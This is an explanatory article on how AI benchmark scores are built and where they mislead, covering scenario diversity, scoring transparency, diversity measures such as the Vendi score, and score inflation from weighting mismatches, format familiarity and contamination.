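# Scenario diversity and scoring transparency in AI evaluation

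## What a benchmark score is made of

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks together with a rule for turning a model's responses into a number. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use the scores to compare models and track progress. Regulators have started to depend on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

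A benchmark score is useful only if it supports some conclusion beyond the questions in the test. People use a score on a list of school problems, for example, to judge whether a model can do arithmetic or whether it can reason. The benchmark may lack scenario diversity, meaning that its situations are too few or too alike to support that conclusion. It may also lack scoring transparency, meaning that the evaluator does not disclose how the responses became a number. Both weaknesses are easier to see after following a single answer from the question to the published percentage.

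### One answer, from question to percentage

GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, is a collection of arithmetic word problems that the AI company OpenAI released in 2021. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, describe problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and that a bright middle school student should be able to solve. Hired contractors wrote them. The dataset's information page, Hugging Face's *Grade School Math 8K*, lists 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. (Hugging Face is a platform where people share models and datasets.)

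In one of the test problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to work out her daily takings, which are (16 − 3 − 4) × $2 = $18.

The scenario is the situation somebody chose before anyone wrote this question. Here it is a very short story in English that supplies every necessary number, has one correct numerical answer, and carries no consequences if the model gets it wrong. The test item is the particular question plus whatever a grader needs to mark it. Here that is a worked solution which, in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, ends with four hash signs and the number 18. Replacing Janet's ducks with Omar's hens and changing 16 to 20 would create a new item in the same scenario. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which covers many benchmarks, uses "scenario" more broadly and treats the whole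 of GSM8K as one. The narrower sense is more helpful for judging diversity because it lets a reader ask how many different situations a benchmark contains.

A harness wraps the question in a prompt before the model receives it. The harness is the software that feeds items to the model, collects its outputs and scores them. Evaluators can choose among many harnesses, each with its own wording and default settings. In Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, part of a public collection of evaluation code from the UK government, the prompt instructs the model to work step by step and finish with a line that starts with "ANSWER:". By default the harness also supplies ten solved examples. EvalScope, another harness, uses the same duck problem but requires the model to put its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. Neither prompt is wrong, but each adds a small test of following instructions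 to the test of arithmetic.

Some benchmarks have a further layer called the scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and lets it act in several steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, calls this layer an "agent harness" and points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together. The duck problem needs no scaffold, although the original experiments came close to using one. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to mark calculations in a special notation, and whenever a model used the notation, a calculator supplied the result. A score obtained this way mostly reflects how well the model sets up the problem, while a score obtained without the calculator also depends on whether the model can multiply.

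Now suppose the model does the arithmetic correctly and ends with "Janet earns $18 a day, or $126 over a week." A human marker would accept this, but a program has to find the answer first. XTuner, a library for training models, has two settings for doing this on GSM8K. The "strict" setting accepts only a number that follows four hash signs, so it finds nothing. The "flexible" setting takes the last number in the text, so it finds 126. Either way, the model gets no credit for a problem it solved. If it had stopped after "$18 a day", only the flexible setting would have marked it right.

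GSM8K is usually graded by exact match, which compares the extracted number with the reference answer and gives one point or none. The reasoning is not graded. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and these receive full credit. The reference answers are also imperfect. Other contractors re-solved every problem, and the researchers repaired or discarded the disputed ones, but contractors still disagreed about 1.7% of the problems in a further check. If the same rate holds in the test set, about 22 of the 1,319 items are faulty or ambiguous, and a difference between two models that both score above 98% may have little to do with arithmetic.

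Exact match fails where many different responses would be acceptable, as with an essay or a piece of advice. Evaluators then often use a judge model, a language model that reads the response, usually alongside a reference answer or a list of criteria, and grades it. The judge also makes mistakes, which affect the score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and backed by ten governments and their AI institutes, recommends comparing the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample. An evaluator can also use a judge where exact match would work. One user's settings file for GSM8K on Hugging Face keeps the same items but changes the scoring rule, running each item four times and sending the responses to a judge model.

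The last step is averaging. With n items and a mark sᵢ of 1 or 0 for each, the score is

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

so the duck problem is worth 1/1,319, or a little under 0.08 percentage points. A model with 1,253 correct answers scores 95.0%. Even here the evaluator has choices to make. Imagine that 20 of the 66 failures happened because the connection to the model timed out. An evaluator who drops those items instead of counting them as wrong will report 1,253 out of 1,299, or 96.5%, without a single answer having changed.

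Repeated attempts widen the range much further. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts. All three numbers accurately describe the same agent, but a headline that reads "95% on GSM8K" doesn't specify which of these measures was used.

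### From phenomenon to claim

Extraction, grading and averaging are the middle steps of a longer argument, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides into four parts. The phenomenon is the abstract ability or tendency of interest, a task stands in for it, a metric scores the responses, and the score supports a claim about the phenomenon. For GSM8K, the paper identifies the phenomenon as multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task as answering grade-school word problems in a few words, and the metric as exact match. The claim is whatever someone concludes from the result. Cobbe and colleagues themselves suggested that the dataset was useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of large language models, which is much broader than the ability to solve grade-school word problems.

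*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) describes a similar chain, borrowed from the social sciences, with a useful extra step at the start. Researchers turn a "background concept" into a "systematized concept" before they build any instrument. For GSM8K, this would mean saying what counts as mathematical reasoning before writing the first word problem. This step is easy to skip because a finished set of problems can look like a definition.

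How much the score supports depends on how far the claim reaches. The US standards agency makes a helpful distinction in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give conditions that are together sufficient for moving from the questions in hand to new ones:

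- The test data must be independent of the model.
- The items must be independent random draws from a single distribution.
- There must be enough items for the average to settle near its true value.

Weaker versions of these conditions will sometimes do, usually at the price of wider margins of error.

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, violates the requirement of independence. A contaminated model may produce "18" from memory, and exact match gives that answer the same score as one reached by arithmetic. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in its scores.

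Even a large, random and uncontaminated sample of GSM8K-style problems would only support conclusions about other GSM8K-style problems. Extending those conclusions to "mathematical reasoning" also requires construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the attribute, or construct, that the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that early testers considered a test valid for whatever it predicted. That works for a typing test, because an employer can later count the typing errors, but not for attributes such as intelligence or reasoning in language models, which have no single outcome to check against. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed construct validity for attributes of this kind in 1955.

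On this view, validity is a property of an interpretation, not of a test. The same GSM8K score can be good evidence that a model handles school word problems but poor evidence that it can analyse a contract. Bean and colleagues roughly agree. They consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but are uneasy when readers treat the result as evidence of logical reasoning.

Content validity, the part of construct validity that matters most for scenario diversity, is whether a test's content represents all the important aspects of the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Mathematical reasoning, as ordinarily understood, includes writing a proof and noticing that a problem has no solution, but GSM8K items all have numerical answers and require nothing beyond early algebra. The educational researcher Samuel Messick called this sort of gap construct under-representation. His other main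 threat to validity was construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something besides the construct. The model that lost its point by mentioning $126 a week is an example, because its mark depended on how it ended a sentence. The *Assessment Glossary* of the NCME, the US professional body for educational measurement, still lists both problems.

### Where the two weaknesses sit

Scenario diversity concerns the step from phenomenon to task, where a designer picks some situations to represent all the situations the claim covers.

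The scoring rule is the full procedure that turns a model's outputs into a score, including answer extraction, grading, exclusions and averaging. It is transparent if the evaluator discloses it in enough detail for an outsider to apply it to the same outputs and get the same score. An outsider who wants to repeat the whole test also needs to know the prompt and the scaffold, which affect the outputs before scoring begins. A transparent rule can also be a bad rule. XTuner's extraction code would still fail the model in the example, but people can notice the problem because the code is public.

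Scoring errors and narrow coverage are separate failures, and fixing one does not fix the other. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that a scoring guide that mis-scores the responses in hand fails before anyone tries to extend the result to new cases. Conversely, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can repeatedly yield the same score while covering too little of its construct.

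| | Open scoring rule | Hidden scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad set of scenarios** | Outsiders can recompute the score, and it bears on the full claim. | The model faced a suitable variety of situations, but outsiders cannot tell what counted as success. |
| **Narrow set of scenarios** | Outsiders can recompute the score, but it supports a claim about only a few kinds of situation. | Outsiders can neither recompute the score nor tell how far it extends. |

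GSM8K, when scored with public code and read as a test of general reasoning, belongs in the bottom left cell. Two laboratories could score the same outputs and agree on 95.0% without learning anything about how well the model handles proofs. Because the score is reproducible, readers may trust the claim about general reasoning more than they should.

A company in the top right cell might test a model on 5,000 varied tasks from law, medicine and accounting and announce a success rate of 82%, but keep the judge model's instructions private. The model may have completed 4,100 tasks, or it may have completed 3,000 and made partial progress on another 1,100, which the judge was told to count as successes. In the second case, the rate would be 60% if only completed tasks counted. Even if the tasks were excellent, a reader could not tell which had happened.

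The weaknesses are distinct, but their remedies can conflict. GSM8K's scoring rule fits in a sentence because every item ends in a single number, and that uniformity is partly why the benchmark is narrow. Tasks closer to professional work tend to have many acceptable outcomes, so they call for judge models, detailed criteria and decisions about partial credit, all of which are harder to disclose in full. A designer who cares only about a clean, reproducible score will therefore be tempted to write more problems with single-number answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, at the expense of what they wanted to know.

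## What makes a set of scenarios diverse

Designers often describe their benchmarks as diverse, but the word has several meanings. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) found that authors across language research also call datasets diverse without specifying in what respect. A diverse benchmark might have many items, cover many kinds of situation, contain those situations in realistic proportions, or be run under many different conditions. These properties support different conclusions, and a benchmark can have one without the others.

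### Four meanings of diversity

A test made of 10,000 rewordings of the GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks would only estimate how often a model can solve that one problem. The test would be more than seven times the size of the real GSM8K test, and a score of 90% would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points.

A benchmark's target population is every situation to which people want to apply its score, and its coverage is the share of the kinds of situation in that population that it tests at all. If only 50 domains matter, a benchmark with one item from each has complete coverage but measures performance in any single domain poorly. A model that can do 60% of legal tasks will either pass or fail the one legal item, so its score on law will be 100% or 0%.

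Representativeness is how closely a benchmark's mix of situations matches the mix in the target population. Suppose that an office assistant's work is 50% writing emails, 30% summarising documents, 10% fixing spreadsheets and 10% reviewing contracts, and that a model succeeds at 90%, 80%, 40% and 20% of these tasks respectively. The model would score 75% on a benchmark with the same mix but 57.5% on one with equal numbers of each task, even if every item were excellent.

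Coverage and representativeness sometimes conflict. If one request in 100 concerns a medical emergency, a random sample of 100 requests has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no emergencies. Designers who care about rare but serious situations have to include them more often than they occur in ordinary use, then give them less weight in any average that describes ordinary use.

Evaluators can also keep the items fixed and vary how they run the test, for example by changing the instructions, the answer format or the available tools. Without this variation, even a benchmark that covers every domain could produce a score that holds for only one way of running the test. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the model OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, when each possible answer had its own prompt and there were no solved examples. It scored 30.2%,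 not far above guessing, when a single prompt listed all the answers after five solved examples.

The 10,000 rewordings would be a good test of whether a model solves the duck problem consistently. Language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing, and Bean and colleagues recommend including variations that test for this.

### The effective number of kinds

Counting categories is a natural way to measure variety, but a benchmark with four categories may have nearly all its items in one of them. The effective number of kinds takes the proportions into account. If p_k is the share of items in kind k, then

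effective number of kinds = 1 / Σ p_k²

The office tasks have shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36, and 1/0.36 is about 2.8, so the set is about as varied as one with 2.8 equally common kinds, although it has four labels.

The sum in the formula is the chance that two items drawn at random are of the same kind, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. With four equally common kinds, that chance is one in four and the effective number is 4. If all the items are of one kind, the chance and the effective number are both 1.

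The idea comes from ecology, where researchers describe species diversity with a family of such measures called Hill numbers. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a system with a Hill number of h is as diverse as one with h equally abundant species. These measures differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds. One based on Shannon entropy gives 3.2 for the office tasks instead of 2.8, so anyone who publishes an effective number should also name the formula.

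A higher effective number isn't always better. If half of real requests are for emails, the uneven set matches the population better than an even set with an effective number of 4. The formula also ignores kinds with no items, so a benchmark could have an effective number of 4 while omitting 40 other kinds of office work.

Readers can sometimes make a rough check of diversity using only the largest category's share. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026), which tests AI agents that work with unreliable colleagues, sorts 1,000 groups of tasks into 14 application domains, and the largest domain has 15.5% of them. The effective number of domains must therefore be at least 1/0.155, or about 6.5, whatever the other shares are. However, the researchers sorted the tasks into domains after the tasks were written. Categories based on existing tasks can describe the mix, but they can't show which domains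 are missing.

### Who draws the categories

The result also depends on where the boundaries fall. Here are the same 100 office tasks under different labels:

| Categories | Items in each | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, summaries, spreadsheets, contracts | 50, 30, 10, 10 | 2.8 |
| The same, with emails split by recipient into five groups | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 30, 10, 10 | 6.3 |
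| Spreadsheets and everything else | 10, 90 | 1.2 |

A designer who wants an impressive number of categories can split the largest one. The split can still be informative if the new categories call for quite different behaviour, as emails to customers and emails to colleagues may.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, checked designers' categories against how models perform, using 22 benchmarks and more than 8,400 model evaluations. They recorded which models passed which items, subtracted each item's average pass rate, and extracted the separate patterns in how models differ. They then put each pattern's share of the variation into the same formula, 1/Σp². The result is close to 1 if all the items rank the models the same way.

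The designers' categories were an unreliable guide to diversity. MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, has 14 subjects, but the subject scores gave a result of only about 1.1 because models that did well in one subject did well in the others. Analyzing the individual questions gave 6.8, so the level of detail also matters. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software tools, has 20 categories and a result of 1.5. BigCodeBench has one label, practical coding, and a result of 29. However, only eight or nine of its patterns could be distinguished from chance, and two or three were reliably reproducible. Topics explained little of this variety, since a hundred BigCodeBench tasks from one software library gave about 18 and a hundred from seven libraries gave about 19.

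These numbers help identify redundant scores, but they depend on the models tested as well as the benchmark. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), which uses a related method, reports 1.8 effective dimensions for a popular leaderboard when it includes all 4,576 models and 3.9 when it includes only the top tenth. Biology and physics also remain different subjects even if today's models are equally good at both, so a hospital that wants to know how a model handles biology still needs biology questions. Low correlations can also mislead. In *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a benchmark of 77 game-development tasks, the median correlation between the scores on two tasks is only 0.23, but its developers caution that this doesn't establish that the tasks differ in meaning.

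### Measuring similarity instead

Another approach avoids categories and measures how alike the items are. Researchers usually do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces for each text, with similar texts getting similar lists. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, convert the similarities into an effective number. They put the similarity of every pair of items into a table, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for identical ones, and divide the table by the number of items, n. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1 and play the role that the shares p_k play above. The score is

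Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

A pair of items has a score of 1 if they are identical, about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5, and 2 if they are unrelated.

If the similarity measure treats all 10,000 rewordings of the duck problem as identical, their Vendi score is exactly 1, which seems right. But embeddings also reflect differences in wording. If every pair of rewordings had a similarity of 0.95, the score would be about 1.9. At 0.8 it would be about 10, because thousands of small differences add up. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to the other Hill numbers, and the version that corresponds to 1/Σp² would give only 1.1 and 1.6 instead of 1.9 and 10. The same problem could therefore count as one kind of situation or as ten, depending on the similarity measure and the version of the score, and few readers would notice either choice.

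Similarity measures are more convincing when used to detect repetition. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) audited 115 video question-answering benchmarks. It multiplied the similarity of the videos by the similarity of the questions, so two items had to match on both to count as alike. In samples of 200 items, the median Vendi score was 32. Near-duplicate questions made up at least half the items in 63 of the benchmarks. Giving less weight to items in larger groups of duplicates changed accuracy by more than 1% on 93 benchmarks.

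There is no agreed best measure of diversity. Su and colleagues compared 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items that differed in only one respect at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items fell into them, or how far apart the categories were. None of the measures responded to just one of these. The most widely used, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives. On sentences from Wikipedia, Graph Entropy's ordering of the collections had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the correct order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Using a different embedding model changed some of the results. It is unclear how far findings about single Wikipedia sentences apply to benchmark items, which can be several pages long.

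A more basic problem is that the text may leave out much of a scenario. "Delete the old log files" is the same request in a practice folder and on a hospital's live server, but the stakes are very different. For agents, *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) proposes comparing the sequences of tools that the tasks require, for example by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Another option is to use human judgement. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) reports a Vendi score alongside the number of groups into which experts sorted the tasks. For most benchmarks, a published list of categories with the number of items in each seems the better starting point, because people can dispute a list more easily than an embedding.

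### How designers choose items

Bean and colleagues, whose review appeared in November 2025, had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language research conferences. The reviewers distinguished four ways of choosing items:

| Method | What the designer does | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience sampling | Takes data that is already easy to get | 39.3% | 12.3% |
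| Targeted sampling | Defines a space of tasks and deliberately picks items within it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion sampling | Filters a larger collection by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random sampling | Defines a space of tasks and draws from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Many benchmarks combine methods, so the shares overlap. The total for convenience sampling consists of the 12.3% that used nothing else and a further 27.0% that used it as part of their strategy. (The paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0%.)

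Convenience sampling is a problem because the data was made for other purposes. The review gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from them won't test how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Targeted sampling helps coverage because the designer can include rare kinds of situation. One benchmark in the review gathered news sources with opposing opinions to test whether models could combine them. However, the proportions reflect the designer's decisions and may not match those in real use. Criterion sampling is easier to repeat, but the scenarios it selects depend on the rules and the original collection. For instance, literature-search questions based on recent machine learning papers provide little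 evidence of how well a model can search for history papers.

Of the four methods, only random sampling gives a statistical reason to expect the sample to resemble its source. But it requires a source to draw from, and a random sample of an existing benchmark represents only that benchmark. Stratified sampling combines the methods' advantages by dividing the target population into kinds and drawing at random within each. Designers can then take extra items from the rare kinds and give those items less weight in the average.

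Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer a question in plain language, while 40.7% used at least some artificial tasks and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Better sampling alone can't fix this, because even a perfectly random sample of artificial tasks represents only artificial tasks.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks and many that AI companies released on their own. But errors of a few percentage points would not change the finding that random sampling is uncommon.

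### HELM's grid

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM, was an early attempt to choose scenarios from an explicit plan. A team led from Stanford University published it in 2022, when most broad evaluations were collections of existing datasets. The team defined a scenario as a combination of a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers the kind of text, who produced it and when. One example is answering questions about present-day clinical notes written by doctors in English.

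The team selected 16 core scenarios and seven types of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Pairing each scenario with each metric gave 112 combinations, and the team measured 98 of them. They tested 30 models under standard conditions. Before this, models had results for an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the project raised that to 96.0%.

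Because the plan was explicit, readers can see where it was lopsided. The team took its list of tasks from the programme of a 2022 computational linguistics conference, then kept those it judged user-facing. Of the 16 core scenarios, nine were question answering, two were information retrieval and two were summarisation. Sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and miscellaneous classification had one each. By the formula above, these six tasks amount to about 2.8 effective kinds. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), HELM ranked models by how often they beat other models in each scenario, averaged over all 16. Question answering therefore made up more than half of the average.

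*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tried to cover tasks, domains and languages separately, without covering their combinations. Three tasks and three domains make nine combinations, but three scenarios are enough to include every task and every domain. The paper acknowledges that this could hide important interactions, such as poor detection of toxicity in text by marginalised groups. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) scores coverage on each dimension of its taxonomy and averages the scores, so a benchmark could also score well while missing most combinations.

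HELM is worth remembering for its long account of what it left out. It had no biomedical, financial, educational or customer service data. It tested only English and had no evaluations by age or socioeconomic status. The team also pointed to new commercial uses, such as writing advertising copy, that researchers had barely begun to test, and called its own priorities among these gaps "deeply subjective".

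Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) continued to extend HELM for several years. CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) describes an Arabic leaderboard that used at most 1,000 random items from each subset, to reduce the imbalance between large and small subsets. According to CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Volunteers look after the software and the leaderboards are still available, but the maintainers will not add new evaluations to them.

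### Is there a target population?

Coverage and representativeness require a target population. For a spam filter, this is the emails it receives. It is much less clear that a general-purpose model has one, because people use the same model to write wedding speeches, repair software and ask about rashes. The mix of uses varies between countries and companies, and new uses appear as models improve. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) concedes that nobody can conceive of the full space of tasks before seeing the technology that suggests them. If there is no such population, it makes little sense to criticise a benchmark as unrepresentative.

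This objection is persuasive against anyone who says that a score represents everything a general-purpose model does, but designers can still state which situations their benchmark represents. For example, a designer can sample from the population of emails that British office workers wrote in English in 2026. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers specify the scope of what they measure and acknowledge the aspects they exclude. Many benchmarks would have to change to do this, since more than two in five of those in the review claimed to measure everything their definition covered.

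In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) asks designers of safety tests to list the languages, jurisdictions and settings that a benchmark does and doesn't represent. In a small experiment that illustrates why, Gaikwad translated harmful requests from HarmBench, an English safety benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave no unsafe responses to 75 requests in English, but gave between five and eight in each of the other languages, or 35 out of 375 in total.

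The evidence is modest because Gaikwad tested one fairly old model and used software both to translate the requests and to label the responses. The 375 requests are also just 75 requests, each in five languages, so they are less informative than 375 separate ones. Still, an evaluator who used only the English version would have reported a perfect record, and a Swahili speaker would have needed to know that the test was only in English to see that the record might not apply to Swahili.

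A stated scope also lets users substitute their own target population, if the designer publishes a separate score for each kind of situation and tests enough items of each. The model that scored 75% on the office tasks would succeed at only 34% of the work in a law firm where 80% of requests involve contracts and 20% involve emails. If the firm also wanted help with court filings, it would see from the list of exclusions that it needed to test those separately.

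## How a narrow set of scenarios inflates a capability score

The same model scored 75% on the office benchmark's mix of work and 34% on the law firm's. A mismatch between two mixes of work is the simplest way for a narrow benchmark to mislead, and a short formula gives the size of the resulting gap in scores.

### The weighting error

Suppose a model succeeds at a rate of p_k on situations of kind k. The benchmark gives that kind a weight of v_k and real use gives it a weight of w_k, with each set of weights adding up to 1. The benchmark score is Σ v_k p_k and the success rate in use is Σ w_k p_k, so

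score − success rate in use = Σ (v_k − w_k) p_k

A coding model that completes 80% of small fixes and 30% of new features would score 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% on a benchmark with 90% small fixes and 10% new features. For a software team whose work is 40% small fixes and 60% new features, it would succeed only 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50% of the time. The benchmark score would be 25 percentage points too high for this team, even if every item were sound and marked correctly.

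With only two kinds of work, the formula simplifies to (v₁ − w₁)(p₁ − p₂), which here is 0.5 × 50 = 25 points. A lopsided mix therefore doesn't inflate the score if the model is equally good at both kinds.

A narrow benchmark can also understate a model's capability. If the benchmark had 10% small fixes and 90% new features, the same model would score 35%, and the team would find it better than its score suggested. Similarly, a benchmark of olympiad problems may understate a model's value to someone who needs help with invoices. Inflation is still the more natural worry for benchmarks made of short tasks with checkable answers, because such tasks are easy to write, grade and train on.

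Omitting a kind of task from a benchmark is worse than underweighting it. On a benchmark with no new features, the model would score 80%. The team could infer that the model will complete 80% of the small fixes, or 32% of the team's work, but it would know nothing about how the model would do on new features, which make up the other 60% of the work. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 92%, and adding more small fixes to the benchmark wouldn't narrow that range.

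### Access and search as part of the mix

The kinds in the formula can also be ways of accessing a model. Evaluators usually use an API, an interface that lets their software send requests directly, while most people use a chat window, often with web search. An evaluator who tests only the API gives it all the weight in the score.

The August 2026 audit *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues) measured how much this matters for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in. The researchers drew 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. They put each question to the model through the API and through the chat site, with and without search, three times in each condition. They collected 4,812 responses within a week.

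| Benchmark | API, no search | Chat, no search | API, search | Chat, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Testing through the API without search would overstate accuracy for people who use the chat site with search by 6.0 points on BBQ and 4.1 points on SafetyBench. On SafetyBench, the API scored higher than the chat site without search but lower with search, so no single correction for the mode of access would work.

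Some of this variation is noise. When the researchers repeated the questions, the model answered 6% to 21% of them inconsistently, depending on the condition, and the difference between API and chat accuracy on BBQ was not statistically significant. But API and chat responses disagreed with each other more often than repeated responses within either mode did. With search on, the two modes shared only about 4% of their cited web pages, a difference that accuracy scores don't measure.

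The audit covers one model, two benchmarks and one week, so its exact numbers may not carry over. The harm it found from search certainly doesn't carry over to the news questions in *LiveNewsBench* (2026), where turning search off lowered models' scores by 17 to 74.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 13%. Whether search helps depends on the kind of question, so a benchmark has to vary both the questions and access to search to show this.

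### Practice for the format

The weighting formula assumes that a model does as well on new situations of a kind as on the benchmark's own items of that kind. If its success rate on the benchmark's items is q_k instead of p_k, the error has an extra part:

score − success rate in use = Σ (v_k − w_k) p_k + Σ v_k (q_k − p_k)

Suppose practice has raised the coding model's success rate on the benchmark's small fixes to 90%, while its rate on small fixes elsewhere is still 80%. Its score rises to 84%, and the error grows from 25 points to 34. A better mix of tasks could remove the original 25 points but would leave some error from the model's familiarity with the benchmark's tasks.

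Models can become familiar with a test's format through training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for when developers train a model using what they know about an evaluation, without copying the test items. They don't regard this as malpractice, but it can distort comparisons. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, old and new models showed the same relationship between scale and accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, once the researchers adjusted for such training.

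One way to isolate the effect is to give every model the same practice before the test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model (one without later training in how to respond to users), and with versions that other teams had trained further for mathematical reasoning. They first trained each model on a single question with its answer, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, where they rewarded each response that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. The further-trained versions had led by an average of 27 points in published results, but the gap nearly vanished after this practice.

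Models that practised on one half of a benchmark scored almost the same on the other half, so memorised questions don't explain the result. One version, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept its lead, so some further training does seem to add lasting ability.

This is good evidence that much of the 27 points did not reflect a lasting difference in reasoning. It is weaker evidence that all 27 points came from format, because the base model could also have learned some mathematics from the practice. The published scores also came from different papers, which may have used different settings, and the models are small and dated.

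Unfamiliarity with a benchmark can also hide a model's ability. On a clinical benchmark that asks for a diagnosis from a patient's history, examination and test results, the base models did poorly at first. Wang and Heckel report that after the same kind of practice, the models were about as accurate as human doctors. A hospital that saw only the first score would have underestimated what the models could do with modest preparation.

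### Shortcuts that similar items share

Test items built to one pattern often have regularities that a model can exploit to answer correctly without the ability being tested. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) cites research in which models learned to choose the right option on some multiple-choice benchmarks without reading the question.

If training on some of a benchmark's items teaches a model something that works only within that benchmark, its score should rise on the remaining items but not on a different test of the same ability. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for this pattern in Olmo 3, a model with public training data. The researchers trained it on worked solutions to half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on that half, the other half, and a related benchmark. One experiment used MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as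 stories, with a set of detective puzzles as the related benchmark. Another used MBPP, a set of short programming problems, with HumanEval, a similar set, as the related benchmark.

| Training material | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of MuSR items | 66.0% → 87.9% | 66.0% → 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| Exact copies of MBPP items | 46.4% → 63.0% | 46.4% → 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
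| Rewritten MBPP items | 46.4% → 55.1% | 46.4% → 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

The MuSR result fits the pattern, since the model gained more than 20 points on items it had never seen but nothing on the detective puzzles. Training on rewritten MuSR items raised scores almost as much as training on exact copies, while training on text that only resembled the items had very little effect. With exact copies of MBPP items, the model mostly memorised, since its score on the other half barely improved. It seems to have learned some programming from rewritten MBPP items, because its HumanEval score also rose.

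The MuSR experiment can't distinguish the effect of a shortcut in the content from the effect of practice with the format. The detective puzzles also may not be sensitive enough to detect a small real improvement, since Olmo 3 got fewer than three in ten of them right, with a standard error of about 3 points. Even so, a 20-point gain in "reasoning" that doesn't extend to another set of mysteries is poor evidence of general reasoning.

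### Contamination and rewritten items

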